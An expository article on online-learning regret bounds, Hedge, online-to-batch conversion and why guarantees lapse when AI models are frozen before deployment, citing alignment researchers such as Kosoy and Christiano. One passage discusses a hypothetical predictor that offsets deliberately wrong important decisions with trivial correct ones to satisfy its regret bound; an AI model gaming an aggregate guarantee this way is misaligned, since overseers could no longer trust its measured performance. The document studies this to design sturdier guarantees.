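# Online-learning guarantees and AI models that are frozen before deployment

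## What a regret bound promises and how AI models are deployed

Online learning is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies decisions made in sequence, where the learner can use the outcome of each before making the next. Its central results are regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner can do, over a long run of decisions, than the best fixed strategy from a set chosen in advance. Many of these bounds hold for any data, which makes them attractive for deploying AI systems in settings that nobody can describe statistically. However, they require the learner to keep learning for as long as the guarantee runs, and most large AI models stop learning before deployment.

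Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, in his June 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), describes the more familiar theory of machine learning as having two phases. An algorithm first builds a model from a training set, and then someone tests the model on separate data. The theory assumes that all the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). In online learning the two phases interleave, and the data may come from any source, including a hostile one.

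### The protocol and the definition of regret

In each round, the learner chooses something, such as a forecast, an action or an adviser to follow. It incurs a loss, a number that measures how bad the choice was. It then sees some feedback and updates its rule for choosing next time. The theory is about the total loss after $T$ rounds.

Orabona introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared distance between the two. If the opponent drew the numbers from a fixed distribution, the player's best strategy would be to guess the distribution's mean every time, so a natural score would be how much the player's loss exceeds the loss from that strategy. Orabona then keeps this way of scoring but drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. The numbers may now come from an opponent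 who knows the player's method and wants it to fail, and the player's loss is compared with that of the single guess that would have had the lowest total loss on the numbers that came up.

In general form, if the learner chooses $x_t$ in round $t$ and the loss function for that round is $\ell_t$, then

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u).$$

The comparison class $\mathcal U$ is the set of strategies against which the theorist measures regret. The second sum is the total loss of its best fixed member on the same sequence. The learner has no advance information about which member that will be, and it can satisfy a regret bound without ever identifying it. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ on every sequence, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. Its total regret may still grow without limit.

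In the guessing game, guessing the average of the numbers so far has this property. Orabona proves that the method's regret over $T$ rounds is at most $4+4\ln T$, or about 41 when $T = 10{,}000$. The method works because its guesses are stable, not because they predict the opponent. By round $t$, a single new number can move the running average by only about $1/t$, so guessing the old average incurs only slightly more loss than guessing the new one, and the sum of these differences grows logarithmically.

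How much the learner sees after each round matters a great deal. Cesa-Bianchi's example is a classifier that must pick one of ten labels. With full feedback, the learner sees the correct label and can work out the loss for each of the ten choices. With bandit feedback, it sees only whether its own choice was right. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine she played.) Some awkward cases fall in between, such as a spam filter whose users report only on the messages that reached the inbox.

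A bandit learner must sometimes try options that look worse, because it has no other way to discover that they only looked worse through early bad luck. The online essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that a crude method is enough when each option's results follow a fixed distribution. The learner plays the option with the lowest average loss so far and occasionally tries the others, less and less often. A deployed chatbot is closer to the bandit case than to full feedback, because users react only to the answer they see, and nobody observes how they would have reacted to other answers.

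### The Hedge algorithm

The best-known regret bound concerns a learner with $N$ experts. An expert is anything that gives advice, such as a person, a formula or a trained model. Each round, the learner assigns weights to the experts and then sees all of their losses (full feedback). The learner's own loss is the weighted average of these losses, which is also its expected loss if it picks one expert at random according to the weights.

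The obvious strategy is to follow the leader, which means putting all the weight on the expert with the smallest total loss so far. Guessing the running average was this strategy, and it worked because the best guess in hindsight changes only gradually. With experts, the leader can change abruptly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two experts. One has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round onwards, the leader is always the expert about to lose 1, so the follower loses 1 every round while each expert loses 1 every other round. Over 10,000 rounds, the follower's regret is close to 5,000.

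A cleverer deterministic rule does not help. Orabona points out that an opponent who can work out which of the two experts the learner will pick can give that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0 in every round. The learner then loses $T$ in total, while the better expert loses at most $T/2$. The solution is to randomise the learner's choice and require the opponent to fix each round's losses before the learner draws its expert.

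Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, randomises in a particular way. It starts with equal weights and after each round shrinks every expert's weight according to the loss that expert has just suffered:

$$w_{t+1,k}=\frac{w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,k}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_{t,j}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,j}}}.$$

Here $\ell_{t,k}$ is the loss of expert $k$ in round $t$, and the learning rate $\eta > 0$ sets how strongly losses change Hedge's weights. Hedge becomes follow-the-leader when $\eta$ is very large and keeps the weights nearly equal when $\eta$ is near zero.

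The proof of its bound is short. Let $h_t$ be Hedge's loss in round $t$, and define a second quantity, which de Rooij and colleagues call the mix loss:

$$m_t=-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_{k}w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,k}}.$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the update. Over the rounds these denominators multiply together and everything in the middle cancels, so the mix losses add up to

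$$M_T=-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_k e^{-\eta L_{T,k}}\Big),$$

where $L_{T,k}$ is the total loss of expert $k$. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, and the largest term belongs to the best expert. It follows that $M_T$ exceeds the best expert's total by at most $(\ln N)/\eta$. That leaves the difference between $h_t$ and $m_t$, which a standard inequality of Hoeffding's caps at $\eta/8$ a round when losses lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two parts gives

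$$\text{Regret}_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the price of being slow to drop bad experts, and the second is the price of overreacting. They are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and the bound is then

$$\text{Regret}_T\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With two experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.693/2}$, or about 59, which is 0.006 a round. The learning rate that achieves it is about 0.024, so Hedge changes its weights slowly. If one expert loses 1 in the first round and the other loses 0, the weights go from 50–50 to roughly 49.4–50.6. Once an expert's total loss is 100 lower than the other's, it holds about 91% of the weight. On the alternating sequence where follow-the-leader did badly, the weights stay near one half throughout and Hedge's regret is about 30.

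The size of the comparison class enters only through its logarithm. With a million experts in place of two, the bound over the same 10,000 rounds rises from 59 to about 263, still under 0.03 a round. This is why theorists can afford very large classes, at least on paper. (Somebody still has to run a million experts.)

Orabona's bound for the same update is $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, twice as large, because his analysis allows losses from −1 to 1. The bound is also larger when $T$ is not known in advance. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) describes a version whose learning rate falls over time and whose regret stays below $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every $T$ simultaneously. For two experts and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 83. No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ rate in the worst case.

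The worst case is not always the relevant one, and protecting against it can increase regret on easier data. If the losses are i.i.d. and one expert is better on average, follow-the-leader switches experts only finitely often and its total regret stops growing. With its cautious learning rate, Hedge typically has regret that keeps growing at a rate of $\sqrt{T}$. De Rooij and colleagues built FlipFlop, an algorithm that alternates between follow-the-leader and a self-tuning version of Hedge. They proved that its regret stays within a constant factor of follow-the-leader's while it keeps the worst-case guarantee.

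### What the bound requires

The proof assumes nothing about the data except that losses lie between 0 and 1. The bound therefore holds even if the experts copy one another, the data changes over time, or the losses are chosen by someone who has read the code. This is an unusually strong guarantee for machine learning, which is why people hope to extend it to AI systems in open-ended use.

The proof did use the update in every round. The denominators cancel only because each round's weights are the previous round's weights multiplied by the exponential factors. If a learner skips the update, the denominators don't cancel, and the bound does not cover that learner. The learner also needs the feedback that the update uses, which for Hedge is every expert's loss.

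Somebody must also put a good strategy into the comparison class. This requirement is easy to overlook because the bound holds without it, but regret is measured against the best strategy in the class, so low regret means good performance only if that strategy is good. If the better of two experts loses 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected loss is at most 4,059. If the better expert loses 9,000, that limit rises to 9,059. The bound also limits only total regret, so it allows bad stretches, which is why some theorists prove separate bounds for shorter intervals.

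### Why alignment theorists want regret bounds

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and one research programme in the field relies heavily on guarantees of this type. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, restated its aims in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants a general mathematical theory of agents, systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. With such a theory, researchers could prove that a design is safe, or at least support that claim with well-tested conjectures like those cryptographers rely on. The remaining dispute would be whether the theory's assumptions hold for the real system. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls this a "desiderata-first approach", in which researchers write down a precise criterion that would make an algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that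 provably meet it.

Kosoy uses regret bounds because she wants guarantees for each environment the agent might face. An agent that does well on average over many possible universes may still do badly in the one it is in. Regret bounds are the most common guarantee for individual environments in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. They also indicate how much experience an agent needs. Kosoy would like to know, for example, whether an AI system could learn human values within a practical time.

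Low regret would not be enough for safety by itself, because the measure of loss must also be the right one. Kosoy made a similar point about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised and uncomputable model of a perfect agent. Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that AIXI would be as powerful as an agent can be, but very unsafe unless somebody gave it the right utility function, which is itself a hard problem.

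The definition of regret also has to change for agents, since an agent's actions affect what happens to it later. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines it as the expected loss of the agent's policy in an environment, minus the lowest expected loss that any policy could achieve there. A good learner then has low regret in every environment in some hypothesis class. Because the guarantee covers only environments in that class, it again depends on an assumption about the environment, which Hedge's guarantee did not.

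The essay gives an example of how little a regret bound may guarantee outside the hypothesis class. An agent has two actions, one of which always has lower loss. Its hypothesis class contains only bandit environments, where each observation is random and its distribution depends only on the current action. Consider a policy that plays the worse action as long as the observations strictly alternate, then switches permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. In any bandit environment the alternation soon breaks, so this policy has very low regret across the whole class. In a world whose observations always alternate, it plays the worse action for ever. The author admits that the policy is contrived and that ordinary training might never produce it. But a proof of low regret within the class does not rule it out, and the programme was meant to provide proofs. Even within a class,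 there may be no regret bound to prove if some actions are traps, with consequences that no later learning can undo.

Kosoy and her collaborators address the problem of the missing environment by broadening what counts as a hypothesis. Kosoy lists among her papers *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, whose first author publishes as Diffractor. In that paper, a model assigns a convex set of probability distributions to each decision, so it can leave part of the world undescribed. This work is some distance from present-day AI systems. Kosoy told Petillo that she hopes for a theory of deep learning that could be joined to her theory of agents. Failing that, researchers might build new algorithms they understand from the start, or reason by analogy from simple algorithms that have proofs to complicated ones that don't.

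### How a large model reaches its users

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages, both before release. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using example answers to imitate, ratings of the network's own answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The developer then puts the weights on its servers or publishes them for download. Every request uses these same weights until a later model replaces this one.

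The training stages resemble the online protocol. Data arrive in batches, the network predicts and incurs a loss, and an algorithm updates the weights. That algorithm is usually a form of stochastic gradient descent, and Orabona notes that regret analysis applies to it too. But the standard proofs need convex (roughly bowl-shaped) losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex. Kosoy told Petillo that researchers can only partly explain why gradient descent succeeds on it anyway. So training a large model does not by itself provide a regret bound for its weights.

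After release, only half of the protocol continues. The model still acts and still incurs losses, such as a wrong answer about a medicine or a program that deletes the wrong files. Sometimes a user complains or a monitoring system records the failure, but often neither happens, and in both cases the weights stay the same. A model whose weights do not change after release is called a frozen model.

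A deployed system can still learn after its model's weights are frozen, because the model is only one part of the system. A small program around it can keep learning, for instance by running Hedge over several frozen models and shifting weight towards the one that has done best, since Hedge doesn't require its experts to learn. The model can also adapt to its context, the text it receives as input, so corrections early in a conversation change its later answers, but only while that text remains in the input. The developer can also use records of use to train the next release, but that update comes only after the current model has made many more decisions. Finally, the developer can let the weights keep changing during deployment, which comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions but means that the model people are using is no longer exactly the one the developer tested.

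## What happens to the bound when learning stops

If a developer freezes Hedge's weights after it has run for a while, only one of the two steps in the proof of its bound fails. In every later round, the frozen learner's loss is still at most $\eta/8$ above its mix loss, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to each round separately and holds for any weights. The step that adds up the mix losses no longer works.

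Let $w_k$ be the weight on expert $k$ at the moment of the freeze, and follow the learner for $n$ more rounds. The total mix loss depends on the product of the denominators over those rounds. If Hedge keeps updating, the product equals

$$\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_{t,k}},$$

and if the weights stay fixed, it equals

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,k}}\Big).$$

With updates, each expert's whole record goes into a single term, so an expert that never loses contributes its full weight however badly the others do. Without updates, the learner averages over the experts afresh in each round, and no expert's record builds up. Suppose two experts have equal weights, one is right and the other wrong in all of the next 1,000 rounds, and the learning rate is 0.024, as in the earlier example. With updates, the product never falls below one half, so the mix losses total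 at most $(\ln 2)/\eta$, or about 29. Without updates, every round multiplies the product by about 0.988, and the mix losses total about 497.

Better frozen weights would not solve the problem. One of the two options always carries at least half of the weight. If that option is wrong in every round after the freeze and the other is right, the frozen learner loses at least $n/2$ while the better option loses nothing. So every set of frozen weights has some sequence on which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and no frozen learner of this kind is a no-regret learner. (The argument does not cover a language model that receives a record of the earlier rounds as part of its input, since its answers can change while its weights don't.)

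### When the counting starts

Suppose that option A is right in each of 10,000 training rounds, and that the loss is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. Hedge starts with equal weight on A and B and loses about 30 in total before nearly all its weight is on A. By the end of training, its weight on B is around $10^{-102}$. The developer then freezes the model, which always picks A from then on. For the next 1,000 rounds, only B is right.

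Regret since release counts only the rounds after the model went into service. Here the model loses 1,000 and B loses nothing, so the model's regret since release is 1,000, the largest possible. A new copy of Hedge that started at 50–50 on the day of release, with its learning rate set for 1,000 rounds, would have a regret of at most $\sqrt{1{,}000\times 0.693/2}$, or about 19.

Counting regret from the first training round gives a very different result. Over all 11,000 rounds, A loses 1,000 and B loses 10,000, so A is still the best fixed option. The frozen model did exactly as well as A in every round after release, so its regret over the whole history is the same as at the end of training. That regret is about 30, below the theorem's limit of 59 for training. An auditor who counted from the first training round would therefore find no problem, even though the model's last 1,000 answers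 were all wrong.

Continuing to update the model would not have helped these users either. At deployment, B is 10,000 points behind A, and it catches up by only one point a round. Ordinary Hedge would therefore keep choosing A for all 1,000 rounds, as the frozen model does.

| What happens at release | Regret since release | Regret over all 11,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer freezes the model on A | 1,000 | about 30 |
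| Hedge keeps updating its old weights | about 1,000 | about 30 |
| Hedge starts again from 50–50 | about 10 | about −960 |

(Regret can be negative, because a learner that switches at the right moment does better than any fixed option.)

The frozen model and the updating one begin to choose differently only after 10,000 rounds in which B is right. At that point the two options have equal total losses, and the updating learner moves to B. Its regret over the whole history stays at about 30. The frozen model continues to choose A, so its whole-history regret grows by 1 every round. If B is right for 30,000 rounds after release, that regret reaches about 20,030. Freezing the model therefore breaks the guarantee, but the guarantee protected users less than it seemed to, because the model's good record before release allowed a long run of failures afterward.

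The restarted learner did well partly because the change happened to coincide with the release. If A had stayed right for another 400 rounds, the restarted learner would have had to overcome 400 rounds of evidence for A. Its bound of 19 would still hold, but B would now lose 400 over the 1,000 rounds, so the learner could lose up to 419, nearly all of it just after the change. A regret figure for a deployed system therefore means little without the round at which counting starts. Users will mostly care about a count that starts at release or later.

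### Batch and online guarantees

Some guarantees apply to a fixed model, provided the data are i.i.d. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compares such guarantees with regret bounds. He wanted to work out in advance what people could safely build from a very good predictor, so he needed to define "good" precisely. He starts by choosing a comparison class, such as all linear classifiers or all strategies that a living human could carry out.

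A batch guarantee applies to a predictor that has seen enough training sequences. On a new sequence from the same distribution, its expected performance is almost as good as that of the best fixed predictor in the class. An online guarantee is a regret bound, so it doesn't require the sequences to come from the same distribution.

Christiano prefers online guarantees to batch guarantees, which he calls "more or less impossible to use rigorously" in a realistic setting because data that arrive after training usually have a different distribution from the training data. He also thinks online guarantees are almost as easy to achieve. Concern about changing data is common in alignment. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives the example of a model that does well on its training loss but acts unsafely in a different setting, perhaps because the inputs have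 shifted or an adversary has supplied the worst possible prompt.

Christiano is right about the weakness of batch guarantees, but an online guarantee is no substitute if the model is frozen, because it stops applying when learning stops. If the inputs shift after release, the batch guarantee stops applying too, because the distribution has changed. In his essay, Christiano is also sceptical of plans to train a predictor on questions whose answers people know and then rely on it for questions whose answers they don't, because many different models would fit the training answers equally well. He writes that data from one task can reduce the feedback a learner needs on another, but that this is a long way from needing no feedback at all.

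Limited feedback also makes regret larger. If the learner has to try a strategy to find out whether it is good, Christiano expects regret to grow in proportion to the size of the comparison class rather than its logarithm. For a million strategies, the factor would be a million instead of about 14. A chatbot that learned from its users could therefore have a much worse bound than Hedge's, even if its developer never froze it.

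Christiano admits that online guarantees describe an algorithm's behaviour only crudely. In his example, a predictor does at least as well overall as any human and is superhuman at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it gets the detail right, that success can offset a later, completely wrong prediction about something important. If there are more trivial details than important decisions, the predictor can get every important decision wrong and still match the best human in total. In the two-option example, A's lead from training similarly offset 1,000 wrong answers, though those errors were not deliberate.

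Christiano proposes enlarging the comparison class with simple modifications of the predictor, such as a team that uses it for most things but follows ordinary human judgement on the important decisions. The team would do far better than the malicious predictor, which would then fail the comparison. Christiano calls this approach unsatisfying, "to say the least". It also doesn't solve the problem of freezing the model, since even a well-chosen comparison class only helps while the learner keeps competing with it.

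### Using up the regret before release

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) is a guide to Paul Christiano's research that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. In the discussion below it, Christiano said that a system that is trained and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until it receives corrective data, and that this data would generally come too late after a catastrophic failure. A commenter then suggested that, if a bound limits total regret, a developer might be able to make all of the learner's failures happen during training.

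The commenter started from a bound for bandit feedback, $2\sqrt{T\,d\ln d}$, where $d$ is the number of options. With two options, the bound is about 235 after 10,000 rounds and about 247 after 11,000. If the learner's regret has reached 235 when training ends at round 10,000, and the bound holds at both points, the next 1,000 rounds can add no more than about 12, or 0.012 a round. In general, a learner whose regret has reached the bound can add only about $1/\sqrt{T}$ a round (0.01 here), however much the data shift.

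Christiano replied that the commenter had understood the result correctly, but that using up the regret in training was "extremely infeasible". The developer would need to know the exact regret bound, which nobody knows for these systems. They would also have to find every mistake the model could make, which would take perfect adversarial training (training on inputs found by searching for cases where the model fails).

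A further limit on the argument follows from the definition of regret, which protects the learner only as long as some fixed strategy keeps working. Subtracting the total at the end of training from the total 1,000 rounds later shows that the learner's loss over those rounds exceeds that of the best strategy in training by at most 12. If that strategy now fails every time, the learner may too. The commenter had seen part of this difficulty and asked whether the comparison class had to include a strategy that works on all possible inputs. Christiano thought that was too much to hope for. He wanted a class containing some strategy that does well on the cases that actually arise, and he accepted that its existence would need a separate argument.

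The argument also assumes that the learner is still updating. The figure of 247 comes from a theorem about a learner that updates in all 11,000 rounds, so it does not apply to a model frozen after round 10,000. Suppose that A and B alternate during training, so that Hedge finishes at 50–50 with a regret of about 30, and that B is then right for 1,000 rounds. If Hedge keeps updating, its regret grows by about 30 more. If the developer freezes it at 50–50, its regret grows by 500, and this would be true even if the first 30 had already used up the whole bound.

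The argument does work for a frozen model in a special case, where a learner consults 1,024 experts who answer yes or no, and one of them is never wrong. The learner follows the majority, and whenever the majority is wrong, it permanently dismisses everyone who voted with it. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining experts, so the learner can make at most ten mistakes. After the tenth, only the perfect expert is left, so the learner has nothing more to learn and the developer can safely freeze it.

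Suppose the developer freezes the learner after seven mistakes, when up to eight experts remain. If it kept updating, it could make at most three more mistakes, whatever inputs it met. Once frozen, it can no longer remove experts that make mistakes. If all eight remain and five of them are wrong about some new type of input, it will get every input of that type wrong, however many arrive.

Christiano's practical objections apply even in this simple case. To know that three mistakes remain, the developer must know that there were 1,024 experts and that one of them is perfect. Even then, ten is only an upper limit. A learner that stops making mistakes after seven may already be following the perfect expert, or it may not yet have seen the inputs on which the remaining experts disagree. To find out, the developer would have to search for those inputs, which is the adversarial training that Christiano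 considered out of reach. A larger training set doesn't show which is true if it only adds similar inputs. In the first two-option example, Hedge used about 30 of its permitted 59, and another million rounds in which A was right would have used almost none of the rest.

### What unused regret costs after release

Christiano planned to use the guarantee in a way that did not require the regret to run out. His research at the time centred on iterated amplification, in which many copies of a model work together as a slower but more capable system, and that system then helps train the next model. One of the system's jobs would be to look for inputs on which the new model behaves badly. A low average error is enough for this, because the system can repeat the search many times. If it fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, which is much less serious than a deployed model failing on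 10% of its inputs.

The commenter objected that unused regret could ruin this as well. If the learner's total regret is 1,000 below the provable limit, it could get the next 1,000 tests wrong without breaking the bound. Christiano agreed and said the developer should run 1,001 tests, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. (That guarantees only one correct answer. To guarantee that at least 90% are correct, the developer would need about 10,000 tests, assuming that some strategy in the comparison class gets them all right.) He also suggested freezing a model once it seemed acceptable and then testing it for much longer. The freeze is useful here because it gives the testers a fixed target, while the system doing the testing can go on learning.

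This answer works before release, when an error in testing wastes only computing time. The commenter then asked about models that need human feedback to learn. These models might incur their remaining regret at any time after deployment, when a shift in the inputs exposes errors that training missed, and people would have to give new feedback to correct them. Because people are slow compared with AI systems, a developer who waited for this feedback might fall behind competitors, while one who didn't wait would be running a system that nobody had adequately corrected.

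Christiano answered yes. He added that every machine-learning system has this problem, although a system whose developer doesn't care about alignment can take its new training data directly from the world instead of waiting for human judgements. Elsewhere in the discussion, he described collecting the problems an agent meets and training on those. Performance might drop whenever the distribution shifted, but the total shortfall over time would be more or less bounded. The argument holds only if training continues and each mistake is minor enough to survive.

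Christiano pointed out that people don't need to evaluate every decision. If they evaluate a random fraction, the regret bound applies to the decisions they evaluate, and the expected regret over all decisions is at most that bound divided by the fraction. Suppose a system with two options makes 100,000 decisions and people check one in a hundred. Hedge's bound for the 1,000 checked decisions is about 19, so the expected regret over all 100,000 is at most about 1,900, or 0.019 per decision. This assumes that the checks are random and that each correction reaches the model before its next decision. Checking a small fraction of decisions can therefore restore a guarantee if the model keeps learning, but a frozen model gets no benefit from any amount of feedback.

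Christiano hoped to reduce the need for human feedback after deployment by breaking questions down until people only had to answer very simple ones, or none. A model that had learned to handle those might cope with any distribution of larger questions. If iterated amplification worked at all, he thought this approach had an over 50% chance of working. If it failed, he still expected an acceptable outcome, perhaps by training on a wider range of situations that seemed likely to arise, but was not sure anyone could then give a formal guarantee.

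## Converting a low-regret learner into a fixed model

No frozen model can have low regret on every sequence. Under an extra assumption about the data, however, an online learner's regret during training can bound the expected loss of a model that the developer freezes afterwards. A procedure called online-to-batch conversion produces this model from the learner's successive outputs.

### Averaging the learner's models

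Suppose that the training examples $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_T$ are i.i.d. Let $f(x,\xi)$ be the loss of model $x$ on example $\xi$, and let $F(x)$ be its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. An online learner goes through the examples once, and it has to use its current model $x_t$ on example $t$ before it learns from that example. At the end, the developer averages all the models to get $\bar x=\frac1T\sum_t x_t$ and freezes the result. If the loss is convex, which means that the average of two models never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses, then for every $u$ in the comparison class

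$$\mathbb E[F(\bar x)]\le F(u)+\frac{\mathbb E[\text{Regret}_T(u)]}{T},$$

where $\text{Regret}_T(u)$ is the learner's regret against $u$ alone. Orabona proves a slightly more general version, in which some rounds can count for more than others, and credits the plain average to a 2004 paper by Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile.

The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb E[F(\bar x)]\le\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E[F(x_t)]=\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E[f(x_t,\xi_t)]=\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E[f(u,\xi_t)]+\frac{\mathbb E[\text{Regret}_T(u)]}{T}.$$

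The inequality follows from convexity. The next step holds because the learner built $x_t$ from only the first $t-1$ examples, so example $t$ is independent of $x_t$, just as an example drawn after release would be. The last step uses the definition of regret, and the first term on the right equals $F(u)$ because every example has the same distribution.

The theorem applies to Hedge because its loss is convex in its weights. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most 59. If the developer averages the weights from all 10,000 rounds and freezes the average, the frozen model's expected loss is at most 59/10,000, or about 0.006, above the better expert's. If the better expert is wrong on 40% of new examples, the frozen model is wrong on at most 40.6%.

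That figure is an average over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, and the developer has only one. For losses between 0 and 1 and a deterministic learner whose regret is at most $R$, Orabona shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\frac1T\sum_t F(x_t)\le\min_u F(u)+\frac{R}{T}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{T}}.$$

By convexity, the same limit applies to $F(\bar x)$. The new term accounts for sampling luck, which may have made the learner's training losses lower than expected for its models and the best strategy's losses higher than expected. At 95% confidence and 10,000 rounds, this term is about 0.054 and the full limit is 0.06. Sampling luck makes up nine-tenths of the limit, so reducing the learner's regret further would hardly change it.

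Even if the distribution never changes, this guarantee is weaker over long use than a regret bound. An excess loss of 0.0059 a round adds up to 5,900 over a million rounds, whereas a copy of Hedge that kept updating, with its learning rate set for a million rounds, would have a regret of at most 589.

The guarantee covers the averaged weights, not the weights Hedge had reached when training stopped. The final weights are often better. In the earlier example where option A was right in all 10,000 training rounds, the averaged weight on B is about 0.003, while the final weight is practically zero. But a bound on total regret doesn't prevent any single round from going badly, including the last one. Orabona mentions a 2019 method by Ashok Cutkosky that changes the learner slightly so that the guarantee applies to its last model.

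The learner must also use each example only once. If it reuses an example, its current model already depends on that example, so its loss there is no longer a fair estimate of its loss on new ones. A learner that keeps sampling from the same training set gets a guarantee only about its loss on that set.

Developers more often train by looking for the model with the lowest total loss on the training set. Orabona shows that converting an online learner gives a guarantee as good as the one for this method, apart from logarithmic factors. He adds that the standard analysis of this method assumes one can find the exact minimum, while the online analysis covers the model the algorithm actually produces.

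### Without convexity or independence

Because a neural network's loss is not convex, averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. The developer can instead keep one of the $T$ models, drawn at random. Its expected loss equals the average on the left of the high-probability bound, so the rest of the argument stays the same. Or the developer can train on half of the examples and choose the model that does best on the other half. With the same regret bound, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, Orabona's limit on the excess loss of the chosen model is about 0.30, compared with 0.06 for averaging. The limit is loose partly because, among 5,000 candidates, some may do well on the held-out examples by chance.

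Both methods need a regret bound, which large neural networks lack, but part of the proof holds without one. A network's losses on fresh examples, recorded before it trains on them, are a fair estimate of its expected losses. If those recorded losses average 0.10 over 10,000 examples, then with 95% probability the expected loss of a randomly drawn version of the network is at most about 0.125. The regret bound is needed only to compare this loss with that of the best model in the class.

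The independence assumption is harder to replace. If each question in a stream of yes-or-no questions arrives 100 times in a row, a learner that repeats the last correct answer is wrong at most once in every 100 rounds, but it is wrong half of the time on a new question. The proof fails at the step that treats example $t$ as new to the model $x_t$, because 99 times out of 100 the learner has just seen that example.

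Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, make this step work for data whose dependence fades with time. They assume a mixing process, in which the distribution of later examples, given everything so far, approaches a fixed distribution. They judge each model on an example that arrives some number of rounds later, when it depends only weakly on the model's training data. In the stream of repeated questions, a delay of 100 rounds would expose the learner that copies answers. The delay works only if the learner's models change little from one round to the next and similar models have similar losses. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a family of learners that includes Hedge has the required stability.

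Chatterjee and colleagues bound the gap between a trained model's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. The bound is an online learner's regret divided by the number of examples $n$, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as in the i.i.d. case. It covers any training method, because only the proof uses the online learner. Its weakness is the assumption that the data come from a mixing process. They acknowledge that there is no practical way to find out whether an unknown process mixes, or how fast, without already knowing something about its structure. A mixing process also has a fixed long-run distribution, so the result doesn't cover a lasting change in what users ask.

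The proof concerns $F$, the expected loss on the training distribution. If the distribution changes after release, the proof remains correct, but users experience the expected loss on the new distribution instead. If 5% of inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training and the rest are as before, the frozen model's expected loss can rise by at most 0.05. If the distribution changes completely, there is no useful limit on the rise. In the example where A is right throughout training and B is right after release, the averaged model loses about 0.003 a round on the training distribution and 0.997 a round in use.

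A developer can freeze a starting point for further learning instead of a finished model. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, study a learner that receives a series of tasks and looks for a starting point from which a few updates produce a good model for each. They compare its loss on each task with that of the best parameters for that task, average the differences over tasks, and prove an online-to-batch conversion for this average. Their regret bound is smaller when the best parameters for different tasks are close together. The starting point can stay fixed after release, but each new task still requires examples and some further learning.

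### Training on the states a model reaches

So far, the model's actions have not affected its inputs. But for a robot, a driving system or a program that writes text one word at a time, each action helps determine the next input. Such a model's own mistakes can lead it to unfamiliar inputs, even if the world stays exactly as it was in training.

Imitation learning is the standard setting for studying this problem. An expert demonstrates a task, and the learner looks for a policy (a rule that selects an action in each state) that behaves like the expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's recorded states and actions as ordinary training examples.

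Suppose the resulting policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits, an episode has $H$ steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. At each step, the policy has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake. After that, it may be in states the expert never visited, which its training did not cover, and it can lose up to 1 on each remaining step. Its total loss can therefore exceed the expert's by as much as $H^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 for a 100-step episode and 40 for a 200-step episode.

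Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which errors do compound like this. A model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item, with an error rate of 1%, and then has to continue from its own outputs. By their formula it makes about half a mistake in 10 steps and about 29 in 100. (A sequence in which each symbol should repeat the one before behaves this way. One slip makes all the following symbols wrong, until another slip happens to correct it.)

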